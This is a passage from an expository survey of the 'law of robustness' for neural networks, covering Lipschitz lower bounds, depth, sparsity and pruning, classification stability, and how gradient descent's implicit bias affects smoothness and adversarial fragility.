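| 384 | 0.128 | 4.75 | 0.71 |

The slopes stay above √(n/k), as the theorem suggests, but they hardly fall as the network grows, whereas Bubeck and colleagues reported a proportional trend. Shmalo cautions that his penalty only approximates the Lipschitz constant and that he did not run the optimisation to its minimum, so smoother fits may exist. It is still an open question whether two-layer ReLU networks can reach order √(n/k) when k is much smaller than n.

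Smooth activation functions are also mostly open, because their coefficients need not be limited. For a smooth activation function ψ, the two-neuron network

(ψ(u·x + h) − ψ(u·x)) / h

has coefficients of size 1/h. As h shrinks they grow without limit, yet the function approaches the derivative of ψ and its slope stays bounded. For networks with one, two or three neurons, Shmalo uses a different argument and obtains the conjectured rate for every Lipschitz activation function, under conditions on n and d. So few neurons squeeze the inputs into so few dimensions that some inputs with opposite labels come close together.

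The theorem also leaves open whether the logarithm is necessary. When n is at least of order kd²·log(kd), Shmalo lowers it to log(kd), which does not grow with the number of examples. For k somewhat below n, he shows that the conjecture without the logarithm would follow from an estimate that he tests numerically but does not prove.

Shmalo's paper is a single-author preprint from July 2026. Peter cites the result but does not say he verified it, and does not use it in his own proofs. Shmalo discloses that he used generative AI tools to speed up drafting and revision, and says he reviewed all the proofs afterwards. The limit of 2L on a kink is short enough to check by hand, and it held in all 27 random networks he first tested it on, including some with opposing coefficients of a million. These tests do not cover the rest of the proof, which combines the limit with a covering argument and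 concentration bounds close to those of Bubeck and Sellke.

### Depth and shared weights

In a deep network, a change to a weight in the first layer passes through all the later layers, each of which can enlarge it. The sensitivity J can therefore grow exponentially with the number of layers, D. Suppose that no weight exceeds A in size, with A at least 1, that no input is longer than R, and that the network uses each weight in at most m places. Bubeck and Sellke then show that one can take

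J = R·(Amp)^D.

Since J enters the law through its logarithm, the exponent D becomes a factor. For a fit well below the noise level, the bound becomes

Lip(f) ≥ √(nd/(Dp)),

up to constants and logarithms. For networks of a few layers this changes little, but with 100 layers the bound is ten times lower than √(nd/p).

Limiting the layers' norms removes most of this loss. Let B be an upper bound on the product of the spectral norms of all layers, where a norm below 1 counts as 1. Then J is at most B²·m·R·√p, and the bound becomes √(nd/(p·log B)), again up to logarithms. For a network with 100 layers, a million parameters and A = m = R = 1, the general formula gives log J ≈ 1,380. If B is a million, log J is at most about 35, which makes the lower bound on Lip(f) more than five times as large. Even for AlexNet, whose product of norms is about 36 million, log B is only about 17.

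The lower bound √(nd/(Dp)) gets weaker as the depth D grows, but this may only mean that the proof is less precise for deep networks. It doesn't show that adding layers makes a network smoother than widening them would. For the bound to be the true limit at large depth, some networks that fit the noise would need Lipschitz constants exponentially smaller than the product of their layers' norms. Bubeck and Sellke know of no such example.

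They count a shared weight as one parameter, however often the network uses it. The number of uses, m, appears only inside the logarithm. This matters for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at many positions in an image. Suppose the first layer has 100 filters, each with 3 × 3 weights and a threshold, and applies them at 26 × 26 positions in a 28 × 28 pixel image. The layer has 67,600 neurons but only 1,000 parameters. If each neuron also has its own output weight, the network has p = 68,600 parameters in total.

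By the count used in Shmalo's theorem, the same network has up to 67,600 distinct kinks, which gives a rate of √(n/67,600), ignoring the logarithm. With d = 784, Bubeck and Sellke's law gives √(784n/68,600), which is about 28 times as large. Shmalo's bound is weaker here because its proof allows each kink its own direction, with d free coordinates, while each filter has only nine weights. Its advantage is that it holds for weights of any size.

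### Sparse networks, pruning and distillation

In a sparse network most weights are zero. If at most s of the p weights differ from zero, Bubeck and Sellke show that the law holds with

s·log(p(1 + 60WJ/ε))

in place of p·log(60WJ/ε). The extra p inside the logarithm accounts for the choice of which weights to keep. There are at most p^s such choices, and the proof builds a separate net for each. A sparse network thus has to be about as steep as a small dense network with s parameters.

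Pruning produces sparse networks by deleting weights, for instance the smallest ones after training, often with little loss of accuracy. This raises the question of why to train the large network at all. Frankle and Carbin (2018) found that large networks contain sparse subnetworks that reach the full network's accuracy when trained alone from near their initial weights. They called these subnetworks lottery tickets. But they found them by training the full network repeatedly. Attempts to find such subnetworks before training have mostly failed, and the best-known methods do barely better than deleting weights at random.

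Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, use the law to propose an explanation. They call the pattern of kept and deleted weights a mask, and define an effective number of parameters, up to logarithmic factors, as

p_eff = (expected number of kept weights) + I(mask; data).

The second term is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the training data reduces the uncertainty about the mask. It is zero if one draws the mask at random before seeing the data, and it can be as large as the logarithm of the number of possible masks if training determines the mask. For a network that fits the training data to ε below the noise level, the Lipschitz constant is at least of order ε√(nd/p_eff), up to logarithms.

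The proof again starts from the fact that such a network must follow the noise in the labels. The union bound grows with the number of functions that training might choose, whether or not the choice depends on the data. Kumar and colleagues replace it with an inequality from information theory that grows only with how much the chosen function depends on the data. Their bound therefore applies to the output of a particular learning algorithm, whereas the original law covers all functions in the class at once.

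Suppose pruning keeps 500,000 of a network's 10 million weights. There are about 2^(2.86 million) possible masks, so a mask can carry at most 2.86 million bits of information about the data. A random mask carries none, so the effective number of parameters is 500,000. For a learned mask, the bits are added to the remaining weights, which gives up to about 3.4 million. The lower bound on the Lipschitz constant could therefore be up to 2.6 times lower for the learned mask than for the random one. Kumar and colleagues suggest that lottery tickets work because their masks store information from training, which methods that prune before training lack.

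The theory supports this only in part. It is an assumption that lottery-ticket masks carry nearly the maximum amount of information, although Kumar and colleagues found in experiments that subnetworks taken from a trained network have a higher capacity than equally sparse ones pruned before training. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the order notation hides a factor that depends on the size and precision of the kept weights. With W = J = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, each kept weight adds about 20 to the logarithm of the covering number. A learned mask adds at most 5.7 bits per kept weight, or about 4 in the same units. By this count, the mask lowers the bound on the Lipschitz constant by only about 9%. Its effect grows as the share of kept weights shrinks, but only logarithmically.

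Distillation is another way to obtain a small network from a large one, by training the small network to imitate the large one's outputs. Bubeck and Sellke asked whether this could make a small network smooth. It cannot if the small network also fits the noisy labels, because the law covers every function that network can compute, however it was trained. One might also choose the small network's structure after seeing the data, by selecting part of the large network. The bound for sparse networks then applies, and it depends on the large network's size only through a logarithm. Making the large network a million times larger adds about 14 to the factor that multiplies s, so only an exponentially large network would make much difference.

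Distillation can still help if the small network fits the average label g but not the annotators' mistakes, because the law does not apply to such a fit.

### Robust memorisation

A smooth fit outputs the label of each training input throughout a ball around that input. Robust memorisation requires only this, so the network may be arbitrarily steep between the balls. Balls around inputs with different labels must not overlap, so their radius is at most half the smallest distance between two such inputs. The robustness ratio ρ is the radius divided by this maximum.

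Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), cited by Bubeck and Sellke, showed that a class of functions that can robustly fit all well-separated data has a VC dimension of at least order nd. A class with VC dimension V contains at least 2^V functions, one for each pattern of labels on some V inputs, so specifying one function in the class takes at least order nd bits. If each weight has b bits, the network needs at least order nd/b weights.

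The known lower bounds on the number of parameters are much smaller when weights have unlimited precision. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) cites two of them. Memorising n labels takes at least order √n parameters even without robustness, and Li and colleagues (2022) showed that robust memorisation takes at least order √(nd) when ρ is large enough. The square root comes from the standard result that a ReLU network with p weights of any size has VC dimension at most of order p². Setting p² equal to nd gives √(nd).

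For 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, √(nd) is 1,000 and nd is a million. These parameter counts are compatible because they are for weights of different precision. Ignoring constants, 1,000 weights can hold a million bits only if each has about 1,000 bits. With 32-bit weights, the same information takes about 31,000 weights. The law of robustness assumes that W and J grow at most polynomially. At this size, that limits each weight to a few dozen useful bits, so the law's parameter count is of order nd, up to logarithmic factors.

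A network also has to be deep to use so many digits. At a fixed depth, the VC dimension of a ReLU network grows only as p·log p, and robust memorisation again takes about nd parameters up to logarithms, however large the weights are. The version of the law for deep networks also shows the need for depth, since a smooth fit requires Dp to be at least of order nd. Every layer has at least one weight, so the depth D is at most p, and p is at least of order √(nd). In the example, a network with only 1,000 weights would need about 1,000 layers.

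Robust memorisation takes fewer parameters when the balls around the data points are small. Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025) showed that a width of about log n is enough when ρ is below 1/√d, and Yu, Gao and Zhang (2024) constructed networks for every ρ below 1. According to Kim and colleagues, the number of parameters that earlier work had shown to be sufficient rises from about n for small ρ to about nd² for large ρ, ignoring logarithmic factors and assuming d is at most of order n.

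The lower end of this range fits the law. Random inputs on a sphere of radius 1 are about √2 apart, so ρ = 1/√d corresponds to a radius of about 0.7/√d. A function with a Lipschitz constant of about 1.4√d certifies that radius, and the formula √(nd/p) gives about n/2 parameters for it. For ρ close to 1, a Lipschitz constant of about 1.4 is enough, which gives about nd/2 parameters, well below nd². The tents come close to this with n(d + 1) parameters, but they use the exact Euclidean distance from each centre, which a ReLU network can only approximate.

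## Other losses, classification and other measures of smoothness

The law of robustness measures the training fit by squared error and smoothness by the steepest slope. People usually train classifiers with a different loss, cross-entropy, and judge them by their share of correct answers. Changing the loss changes what it means to fit the noise. The Lipschitz constant is also useless when a classifier is judged only by its answers, because an answer such as "cat" or "dog" cannot change gradually.

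### The noise level of another loss

A classifier trained with cross-entropy gives each class a probability, and its loss on an example is −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the recorded label. Suppose again that an annotator mislabels 10% of cat and dog pictures at random. The best predictor gives the true class a probability of 0.9, and its expected loss is −0.9·log 0.9 − 0.1·log 0.1, or about 0.325. This minimum is the conditional entropy of the label given the input, and it replaces σ² as the noise level. A network with a training loss of 0.225 fits below the noise level by ε = 0.1.

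Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness*, prove the law for a family of losses that includes both cross-entropy and squared error. They write the label as a list y with a 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others, so that g(x) = E[y | x] is the list of true class probabilities. Each strictly convex function φ defines a loss called a Bregman divergence:

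D(y, ŷ) = φ(y) − φ(ŷ) − ∇φ(ŷ)·(y − ŷ).

The Bregman divergence D(y, ŷ) is the height of φ at y above the tangent plane to φ at the prediction ŷ, so it is zero if ŷ = y and positive otherwise. It equals the squared error if φ(y) = ‖y‖² and the cross-entropy if φ(y) = Σ yⱼ log yⱼ. Das and colleagues use a theorem by Banerjee, Guo and Wang that g minimizes the expected loss for every Bregman divergence and for essentially no other losses. The noise level is then the expected value of D(y, g(x)), whatever functions the model can represent.

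Their proof splits the loss in the way one splits a squared error into bias and variance:

D(y, f(x)) = D(y, g(x)) + D(g(x), f(x)) − (y − g(x))·(∇φ(f(x)) − ∇φ(g(x))).

Over a large sample, the first term averages to about the noise level. The second is a bias and cannot be negative. The part of the remaining term with ∇φ(g(x)) averages to nearly zero, so the training loss can be ε below the noise level only if the average of (y − g(x))·∇φ(f(x)) is at least about ε. This means that ∇φ(f(x)) must correlate with the noise. For squared error, ∇φ(f) is 2f, which gives the cross term of the original proof. For cross-entropy, it is the list of log-probabilities, up to a constant. If f is smooth and ∇φ has a finite Lipschitz constant on the outputs, then ∇φ(f) is smooth too. The rest of the proof uses isoperimetry and a net, as before.

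Bubeck and Sellke had already used Rademacher complexity to sketch an extension to other Lipschitz losses for a single output. The decomposition does not need Rademacher complexity and works for several outputs.

For cross-entropy with K classes, suppose that the network computes a score between −M and M for each class and that the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. A network that fits to ε below the noise level then has scores with a Lipschitz constant of at least order

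(ε/K)·√(nd/p),

up to logarithms. The range of the scores matters little, since it adds only about 2M to the logarithm that multiplies p. Das and colleagues prove this bound separately because their general theorem applies to the probabilities instead of the scores. The bound it gives is smaller by a factor of Ke^(2M), which is about 220,000 for ten classes and M = 5.

One restrictive condition of the theorem is that each class must have a probability of at least some α > 0 at every input. A very small α is acceptable, because the required sample size grows only with the square of |log α|. But the theorem does not cover cases where a class has zero probability, such as when annotators sometimes confuse cats with dogs and never label a cat as a lorry.

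As with squared error, scaling the scores down does not avoid the bound. With two classes and coin-toss labels, the noise level is log 2, and the loss returns to log 2 as the scores shrink towards zero. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling the scores up keeps lowering the cross-entropy but raises the Lipschitz constant in proportion. The Lipschitz constant of a network trained for a long time may therefore be far above the bound.

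### Several outputs

The factor 1/K comes from treating the outputs one at a time. If K products of noise and output add up to ε, one of them must be at least ε/K. The squared-error version by Das and colleagues has the same factor, and the sample size it requires grows as K³.

Peter obtains a better bound for squared error when the labels and the outputs lie in a ball of radius 1, which includes lists with a single 1. He combines the Lipschitz constants of the separate outputs into a Frobenius Lipschitz constant,

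Lip_F(f) = √(Lip(f₁)² + … + Lip(f_K)²),

and shows that it is at least (ε/512)·√(nd/(cQ)), the same bound as for one output. The sample condition, nε² ≥ 8,192·log(16/δ), does not contain K either.

The usual Lipschitz constant Lip(f), which measures the change in the output vector by its Euclidean length, can be smaller than Lip_F(f) by a factor of up to √K. The function f(x) = (x₁, …, x_K) has Lip(f) = 1 and Lip_F(f) = √K, because each output changes along a different input direction. If all outputs are copies of one function, the two constants are equal. Peter's bound on Lip(f) is therefore smaller than his bound on Lip_F(f) by a factor of √K. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, this factor is about 32, compared with 1,000 in the bound of Das and colleagues.

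Peter also removes the factor √K when the noise is independent of the input. Labels set entirely by coin toss satisfy this condition, but annotation errors generally do not. A wrong label moves y towards "dog" if the picture shows a cat and towards "cat" if it shows a dog, so the distribution of the noise depends on the picture.

### The distance to the decision boundary

A classifier that outputs only +1 or −1 jumps at its decision boundary, so its Lipschitz constant is infinite. The Lipschitz constant of the underlying score is a poor substitute, because rescaling the score changes the constant without changing any classifications. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses class stability S(f), the expected distance from an input to the decision boundary.

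In the classification theorem, the loss is the share of wrong answers, and R* replaces the noise level. R* is the lowest error rate on new data that any classifier in the model class achieves. If an annotator flips 10% of the labels in a two-class problem, R* is at least 0.1. R* can also be positive with perfect labels if the model class does not contain the correct rule. The theorem therefore covers some noiseless problems that the regression law excludes, but its threshold depends on both the model and the data.

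The main theorem is for a finite class of N classifiers, with log N in the role of p. Its conditions, with an absolute constant C, are:

- The inputs lie in a bounded, connected region and satisfy isoperimetry with constant c.
- Log N is at least n, and the region where a classifier answers +1 always contains its own edge.
- R* is at least ε.
- The sample is large enough that C/√n < ε/3 and √(2·log(2/δ)/n) < ε/2.

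With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class with a training error of at most R* − ε then has

S(f) < max{ (3C/ε)·√(c·log N/(nd)), √((8c/d)·log(6C/ε)) }.

For fixed ε and c, both terms are of order 1/√d when log N is near n. When log N is near nd, the first term is of order 1 and hardly restricts S(f) for inputs on a sphere of radius 1. The rate √(log N/(nd)) is the reciprocal of the rate in the regression law, just as a certified radius is proportional to 1/L. Without the conditions on connectedness and edges, von Berg and colleagues obtain only a limit of order log N/(n√d), which is the rate Peter quotes when he describes their result.

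The proof replaces the classifier's jump at the boundary with a ramp. Let h(x) be the distance from x to the boundary, taken as positive where f answers +1 and negative where it answers −1. Dividing h by S/2 and clipping the result to [−1, 1] gives a function with Lipschitz constant 2/S. Bubeck and Sellke's argument limits how well N such ramps can match random labels. The ramp differs from the classifier only within S/2 of the boundary. Since |h| has Lipschitz constant 1 and mean S, isoperimetry implies that at most a share 2·exp(−dS²/(8c)) of the inputs lies that close. Stable classifiers therefore have nearly the same error on the training data as on new data, where the error cannot be below R*.

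The proof that h has Lipschitz constant 1 needs a small correction. It joins two inputs by a straight line inside the region, which requires the region to be convex, not merely connected. In general the Lipschitz constant can be as large as 2, which changes only the constants in the theorem.

### Which classifiers the theorem restricts

Isoperimetry also limits class stability directly, whatever the model's size. Among classifiers that output +1 on exactly half of the unit sphere, the most stable split the sphere into two hemispheres. Their class stability is about 0.8/√d, or 0.025 for d = 1,000. This is below the theorem's limit at log N = n, so the theorem doesn't restrict these classifiers any further.

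Class stability far above 1/√d is possible on the sphere only for classifiers that assign almost every input the same label. One such classifier fits any coin-toss labels by outputting +1 within 1/2 of each training input labelled +1 and −1 everywhere else. A new input is about √2 from every training input, so the class stability S is about 0.9. This classifier has to store the training inputs labelled +1, which takes order nd numbers, and it is useless for prediction. By the theorem, a class with log N near n almost certainly contains no such fit.

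von Berg and colleagues note that their bound on the gap between training and test error improves on the standard one once S exceeds √(c/d), which they call "a mild requirement in high-dimensional settings". On the sphere, where c is about 1, no evenly split classifier meets it. The requirement is more plausible if the cats and the dogs form separate clusters, because the correct rule can then be both stable and evenly split. They say that their framework extends to mixtures of this kind.

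A finite class is realistic because computers store each weight of a network in a fixed number of bits. With 4-bit weights, log N is at most about 2.8p, compared with 22p for 32-bit weights. The theorem therefore applies directly to quantised networks, which store each weight in a few bits, and to networks with discontinuous activation functions.

A finite class is a poor substitute for a class with real-valued weights, because rounding the weights can change many answers at once. Von Berg and colleagues give the example of the score w·tanh(x) for a single input variable x. The classifier can be very stable because its only boundary point is 0, but changing w from 0.001 to −0.001 reverses every answer except at 0.

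For infinite classes they therefore use a measure that depends on the score as well as on the boundary. If the classifier is the sign of a score g with Lipschitz constant Lip(g), its normalised co-stability is the expected value of

|g(x)| / Lip(g).

This is the average certified radius, so it is never larger than the class stability. With p parameters of range W and sensitivity J, the limit has the same form as before, with p·log(1 + 60WJ/r) in place of log N. The spacing r of the net in parameter space must be small compared with the average size of the score divided by J. Otherwise, moving from one point of the net to the next could change the predicted class of many inputs, as in the tanh example. A classifier that fits below R* and has an average certified radius of order 1 therefore needs about nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors.

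### Stability measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10

von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers on both datasets. The widths were 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 neurons per layer. They also trained convolutional networks with widths from 128 to 1,024 on CIFAR-10, and networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1 on MNIST. Training continued until the network classified at least 99% of the training images correctly, and they repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

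To estimate class stability, they attacked each test image with changes of Euclidean length up to 2 and recorded the length of the shortest change that altered the answer. If every attack failed, they recorded 2. For normalised co-stability, they divided the average margin between the two highest scores by an estimate of the Lipschitz constant.

On CIFAR-10, both measures rose with width and then levelled off, as did test accuracy, which stayed around 50% for the fully connected networks. The weight norms did not follow test accuracy in this way. Class stability also rose with width for the convolutional networks and the networks with jumping neurons.

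The eight-layer networks on CIFAR-10 grow from about 1.2 million weights at width 256 to 36 million at width 2,048, or from 25 weights per photograph to almost a quarter of nd. Over this range, √(p/(nd)) increases 5.3-fold. The network of width 128 did not reach 99% within 400 epochs (passes through the training data). von Berg and colleagues describe the agreement with their theory as qualitative, and the experiments do not test the √(p/(nd)) rate.

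The eight-layer networks on MNIST at first contradicted the expected trend, since stability fell as the width increased from its smallest values. The narrow networks needed up to seven epochs to reach 99% and the widest needed two, and longer training with cross-entropy increases margins even after the answers are correct. When all networks trained for seven epochs, stability rose with width throughout. Stability also rose at sufficiently large widths in a series that went up to 16,384. At that width the network has about 1.9 billion weights, 40 times nd, so the theorem no longer imposes a meaningful limit and cannot explain an increase there.

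A further experiment used Gaussian inputs with 784 coordinates and a linear correct rule. When the variance was small, so that c was of order 1, stability rose with width and then levelled off. When the variance was larger, stability rose and fell irregularly and was lower for the widest networks. Von Berg and colleagues caution that confirming this effect would require testing more widths and more complex data.

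These results are compatible with the theorem but are weak evidence for it. The theorem sets an upper limit on stability and does not predict that training will approach that limit. It is also unclear whether the theorem's premise R* ≥ ε holds here, because the trained networks had a test accuracy of 50% but the same architecture may contain much better classifiers. An attack may also miss the shortest change and overestimate the distance to the boundary. Attacks failed mostly on the largest networks, so some of the measured increase may come from weaker attacks.

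### Measures of smoothness that do not require a larger model

Bubeck and Sellke point out that there is no law of robustness for the average squared length of the gradient, since a function can interpolate noisy labels while this average is exponentially small. For example, with 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, the tents around the training inputs have an average squared gradient below 10⁻²⁵, because a random input almost never falls on a tent.

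The tents have about nd parameters, but a much smaller model can do nearly as well on this measure. It projects the inputs onto three fixed directions and places a tent of half-width 10⁻⁹ around each projected training input. Each tent needs three coordinates and a height, so 40,000 parameters are enough. Making the tents ten times narrower multiplies their squared slope by 100 but divides their volume by 1,000, so the average squared gradient falls. At a half-width of 10⁻⁹, the average is below 0.003, although the steepest slope is a billion.

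The Poincaré inequality gives a lower bound on the average squared gradient, of order d times the variance of the function. But the variance of these tents is tiny, because they are zero on all but a small part of the domain. Requiring a larger variance raises the bound, but it still contains neither n nor p.

This small model is still fragile. Suppose it outputs +1 inside the tents with label +1 and −1 everywhere else. In the three-dimensional projection, about 5,000 tents with label +1 are so crowded together that a typical new input is about 0.015 from the nearest one. An adversary who knows where the tents are can therefore change almost any output by moving the input very slightly. Class stability captures this fragility, even though it is also an average, because a narrow tent reduces the distance to the boundary for every input around it.

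Another measure for two-layer networks is the Barron norm, which is roughly the sum of |aᵢ|‖wᵢ‖ over the neurons, where aᵢ is a neuron's output weight and wᵢ its list of input weights. Bubeck and Sellke cite a 2020 result by Bubeck, Eldan, Lee and Mikulincer that a network can be optimal in both size and Barron norm, so a larger network is no smoother by this measure. A network can also have a large Barron norm and a small Lipschitz constant. The ReLU version of the tents, with one neuron per example, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 10, but its sum is 10n, or 100,000 for 10,000 examples. The lower limit on the sum for coin-toss labels is of order √n, here 100.

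Bubeck and Sellke believe, but do not prove, that a variant of the law holds when distance is measured in the ℓ∞ norm. Their method would not give the factor of d for every distribution. For example, if the pixels are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the function f(x) = x₁ has an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of 1 and differs from its mean by at least 1/4 half the time. This means d/c is at most about 44 in the ℓ∞ version of isoperimetry, however many pixels there are.

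The requirement of nd parameters therefore holds only for certain measures of smoothness, and a model can be smooth on average with fewer. The worst-case slope detects the narrow tents, which the average slope misses, but it also counts steep parts far from any data. Das and colleagues list robustness under local Lipschitz constants as an open problem.

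## What training finds

The law of robustness limits how smooth a trained network can be, but it does not show how close training comes to the smoothest possible fit. Training usually uses gradient descent, which changes the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the training error fastest. Many parameter settings may fit the data, and which one gradient descent reaches depends on the starting point, the loss and the architecture.

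### Two models with an explicit solution

For some simplified networks, we can write down the function that gradient descent finds. These networks have the form f(x) = Φ(x)·θ, where Φ(x) is a list of p numbers, called features, computed from the input x by a fixed rule, and θ is the list of p adjustable parameters. The model is linear in θ but need not be linear in x. If the features are rich enough to fit any labels, gradient descent on the squared error, started from θ = 0, converges to the θ with the smallest Euclidean norm that fits them all.

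The random-features model is a two-layer network whose input weights stay fixed at their random starting values. Its features are the outputs of its k hidden neurons, and training adjusts only the k output weights, so p = k.

The neural tangent kernel model lets the input weights change but replaces the network with its linear approximation around the starting weights. Each feature is the derivative of the output with respect to one weight, so p is of order kd. Gradient descent on the network itself gives nearly the same function if the network is scaled so that its weights hardly move. This is called lazy training.

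Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, analysed both models. They measure the sensitivity at a new input z,

S(z) = ‖z‖·‖∇f(z)‖,

where ∇f(z) is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. An adversary who changes z by a small fraction δ of its length can shift the output by about δ·S(z). They call a model robust if S(z) stays bounded as n and d grow.

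For inputs of length 1, the sensitivity S(z) is the local slope at z, which cannot exceed Lip(f). A lower bound on S(z) at a typical input is therefore stronger than the same lower bound on Lip(f), while an upper bound is weaker.

### Why random features stay steep

For random features, Bombari and colleagues prove that S(z) is at least of order n^(1/6), however many neurons the model has. They assume that the inputs are centred, have length √d and satisfy isoperimetry, and that the labels contain noise. Up to logarithms, k must grow faster than both n and d, and n must grow more slowly than d^(3/2). The activation function must be smooth and have a nonzero average slope over a standard Gaussian variable, as the common S-shaped function tanh does.

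This bound remains informative when k is far above nd, unlike the law's bound √(nd/k). For a million examples, n^(1/6) is 10, but the theorem does not specify the constant that multiplies it.

The sixth root is a worst case over the allowed values of n. When n is at least d, the steps of the proof give a bound of order σd/√n, where σ² is the noise level. With d = 10,000 and σ = 1, σd/√n is 100 at n = 10,000 and falls to 10 as n approaches its limit of d^(3/2), which is one million.

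The steepness comes from the linear part of the activation function. If the average slope is not zero, each neuron's output contains a part proportional to w·x, where w is its input weights. Over many neurons these parts combine into a linear function of x, which the shortest θ uses to fit the noise. A linear function needs a steep slope to do this. Dohmatob (2021), in *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness*, shows that a linear model which fits to ε below the noise level has a slope of at least order ε√n on inputs of length 1, the same rate that the law gives for linear functions. When n exceeds d, the d coefficients can fit only part of the noise, which is why the bound for random features drops to d/√n. Adding neurons does not remove the linear part, because it only brings the model closer to a fixed limiting function that also contains it.

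An activation function such as φ(t) = t² has an average slope of zero. In simulations with 1,000-dimensional Gaussian inputs and 400 to 1,600 examples, Bombari and colleagues found that the sensitivity levelled off as k grew when they used tanh, but kept falling with t². They found a similar difference on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their theorem proves only that the term responsible for the lower bound becomes much smaller when the average slope is zero, not that random features with this property are robust.

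Dohmatob measures the root-mean-square length of the gradient over the sphere. No law of robustness holds for this kind of average in general, because a network can confine its steep parts to very narrow regions. The models he studies cannot do this because each is a weighted sum of n functions, one for each training input, and the random features or the tangent kernel fixes the shape of these functions in advance.

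For models that fit well below the noise level, his lower bounds, up to logarithms, are of order

- √n for random features when k is proportional to d, and for infinitely wide random-features and tangent-kernel models when d is larger than n;
- √(n/k) for tangent-kernel models when k is proportional to d.

The second bound equals √(nd/p), because p is about kd. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 neurons, the two bounds are 100 and about 3.2. For some activation functions, the models that gradient descent finds attain both bounds. Choosing better input weights offers limited help if training adjusts only the output weights. For any fixed input weights, Dohmatob obtains a bound of order √(nd/k), divided by the square root of a number that measures how unevenly those weights treat different directions.

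### Tangent-kernel models with even activations

An activation function is even if φ(−t) = φ(t), as with t². For tangent-kernel models with such functions, Bombari and colleagues prove an upper bound on the sensitivity of order

log k · (1 + √(n/k)) · √(n/k).

When k is at least of order n, this simplifies to log k · √(nd/p), which matches the rate in the law except for the logarithm. Gradient descent then finds a model that is robust at typical inputs once p exceeds nd by a logarithmic factor, even if the labels are pure noise.

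An even activation φ removes the linear part of the fitted function. The tangent features are products of x and φ′(w·x), and both factors change sign when x does, so x and −x have the same features. With φ(t) = t² and many neurons, the fitted function is close to a weighted sum of terms (xᵢ·x)², the same form as the quadratic construction of Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj. At a new input on a high-dimensional sphere, these terms are tiny and largely cancel, so the function is flat there.

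This kind of robustness limits what the model can learn. The model gives x and −x the same output, so it cannot learn a rule as simple as the sign of x₁.

The theorem also covers only a narrow range of sizes. It requires k to be at most of order d, and its bound matches the law only if k is at least of order n. For k below n, the bound is of order (n/k)·log k instead of √(n/k). A match therefore requires n to be at most of order d, whereas CIFAR-10 has about 16 times as many training images as input coordinates.

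Bombari and colleagues present the result as a proof of the conjecture that two-layer networks can reach √(n/k), for a slightly different measure of smoothness. It supports the conjecture only for wide networks with about one neuron per example, where constructions like the tents already gave smooth fits. For narrower networks, its rate is no better than that of the earlier construction that groups examples. The theorem also shows that gradient descent finds a fit this smooth by itself, at least when smoothness is measured at typical inputs.

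### Short weight vectors and fragile classifiers

Outside lazy training, a network's weights can move far from their starting values. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir study two-layer ReLU classifiers in this setting in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022). They train with the logistic loss (the two-class form of cross-entropy) or the similar exponential loss, using gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

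Neither loss ever reaches zero, so the weights keep growing even after every training example is correct. Their direction settles, however, and the direction alone determines the answers. According to earlier theorems that Vardi and colleagues use, the limiting direction satisfies the first-order conditions for the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example,

where θ contains all the weights and thresholds. Training therefore favours networks that separate the labels with short weight vectors.

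An example shows why such networks can be fragile. Suppose there are 2,500 training inputs in 10,000 dimensions, each of length 100 and all at right angles to one another, half of them labelled +1. A robust classifier has one neuron per example, with a threshold high enough that each neuron responds only near its own input. Moving a training input by a distance of less than 25 then never flips its classification. But each neuron needs a sizeable threshold and output weight, so ½‖θ‖² is about 2,500.

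Two neurons without thresholds can fit the same labels. The first neuron's weights are the sum of all the +1 inputs, divided by 10,000, and the second's are the same for the −1 inputs. The output is the first neuron minus the second, which equals the label at every training input, and ½‖θ‖² is only about 0.7 once the weights are balanced between the layers. This network is fragile because all the examples with one label share a neuron. Let z be the sum of all yᵢxᵢ, rescaled to a length slightly above 2. Subtracting z from any +1 input, or adding it to any −1 input, flips the sign of the output.

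Vardi and colleagues prove that the same happens in every network that satisfies the first-order conditions. If the inputs have length √d and are nearly at right angles, and both labels are common, then adding or subtracting a multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ with length of order √(d/n) flips the network's answers on all n training examples. When the inputs are rescaled to length 1, this change has length of order 1/√n, which is about the size needed to flip the answers of a linear fit with slope √n.

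The result holds at every width and from every starting point, provided training ends up classifying all examples correctly. Having more than nd parameters therefore doesn't protect a network, because training is still biased toward short weight vectors however many neurons are available. The result also doesn't require label noise. The perturbation depends only on the training data, so the same one works against every two-layer network that training might reach. This resembles the finding that adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another.

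The theorem allows at most about d/3 examples when the inputs are at right angles to each other. For random inputs the limit is of order √d/log d, which is roughly 11 examples in 10,000 dimensions, ignoring constants. A second version allows large datasets but restricts how many examples sit exactly at the margin, where yᵢf(xᵢ) is smallest. In experiments with datasets much larger than d, Vardi and colleagues found that the same perturbation still flipped almost all the labels, and that the size needed did not change with the network's width. These results apply to training on unchanged inputs. They do not rule out that adversarial training, which uses a different objective, finds the robust network.

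### Width, depth and the starting weights

In *Robustness in deep learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) derive upper bounds for deep ReLU networks in lazy training on the effect of a small input change in a random direction, averaged over the inputs and starting weights. This is a weaker test than an adversarial change, because a random direction in d dimensions captures only about 1/√d of the gradient's length. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, an adversarial change of the same length can alter the output about 55 times as much.

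For a network with L layers, m neurons per layer and o outputs, the typical output change per unit of input change is at most of order

√(L³m/d)·exp(−m/L³) + √(o/d)

under He initialisation, a common way to draw the starting weights. The first term grows with width until m = L³/2 and then falls. With ten layers, ten outputs and d = 3,072, the bound is about 7.8 at a width of 500 and about 0.06 at a width of 10,000, before constants. This may explain why earlier papers disagreed on whether wider networks are more or less robust.

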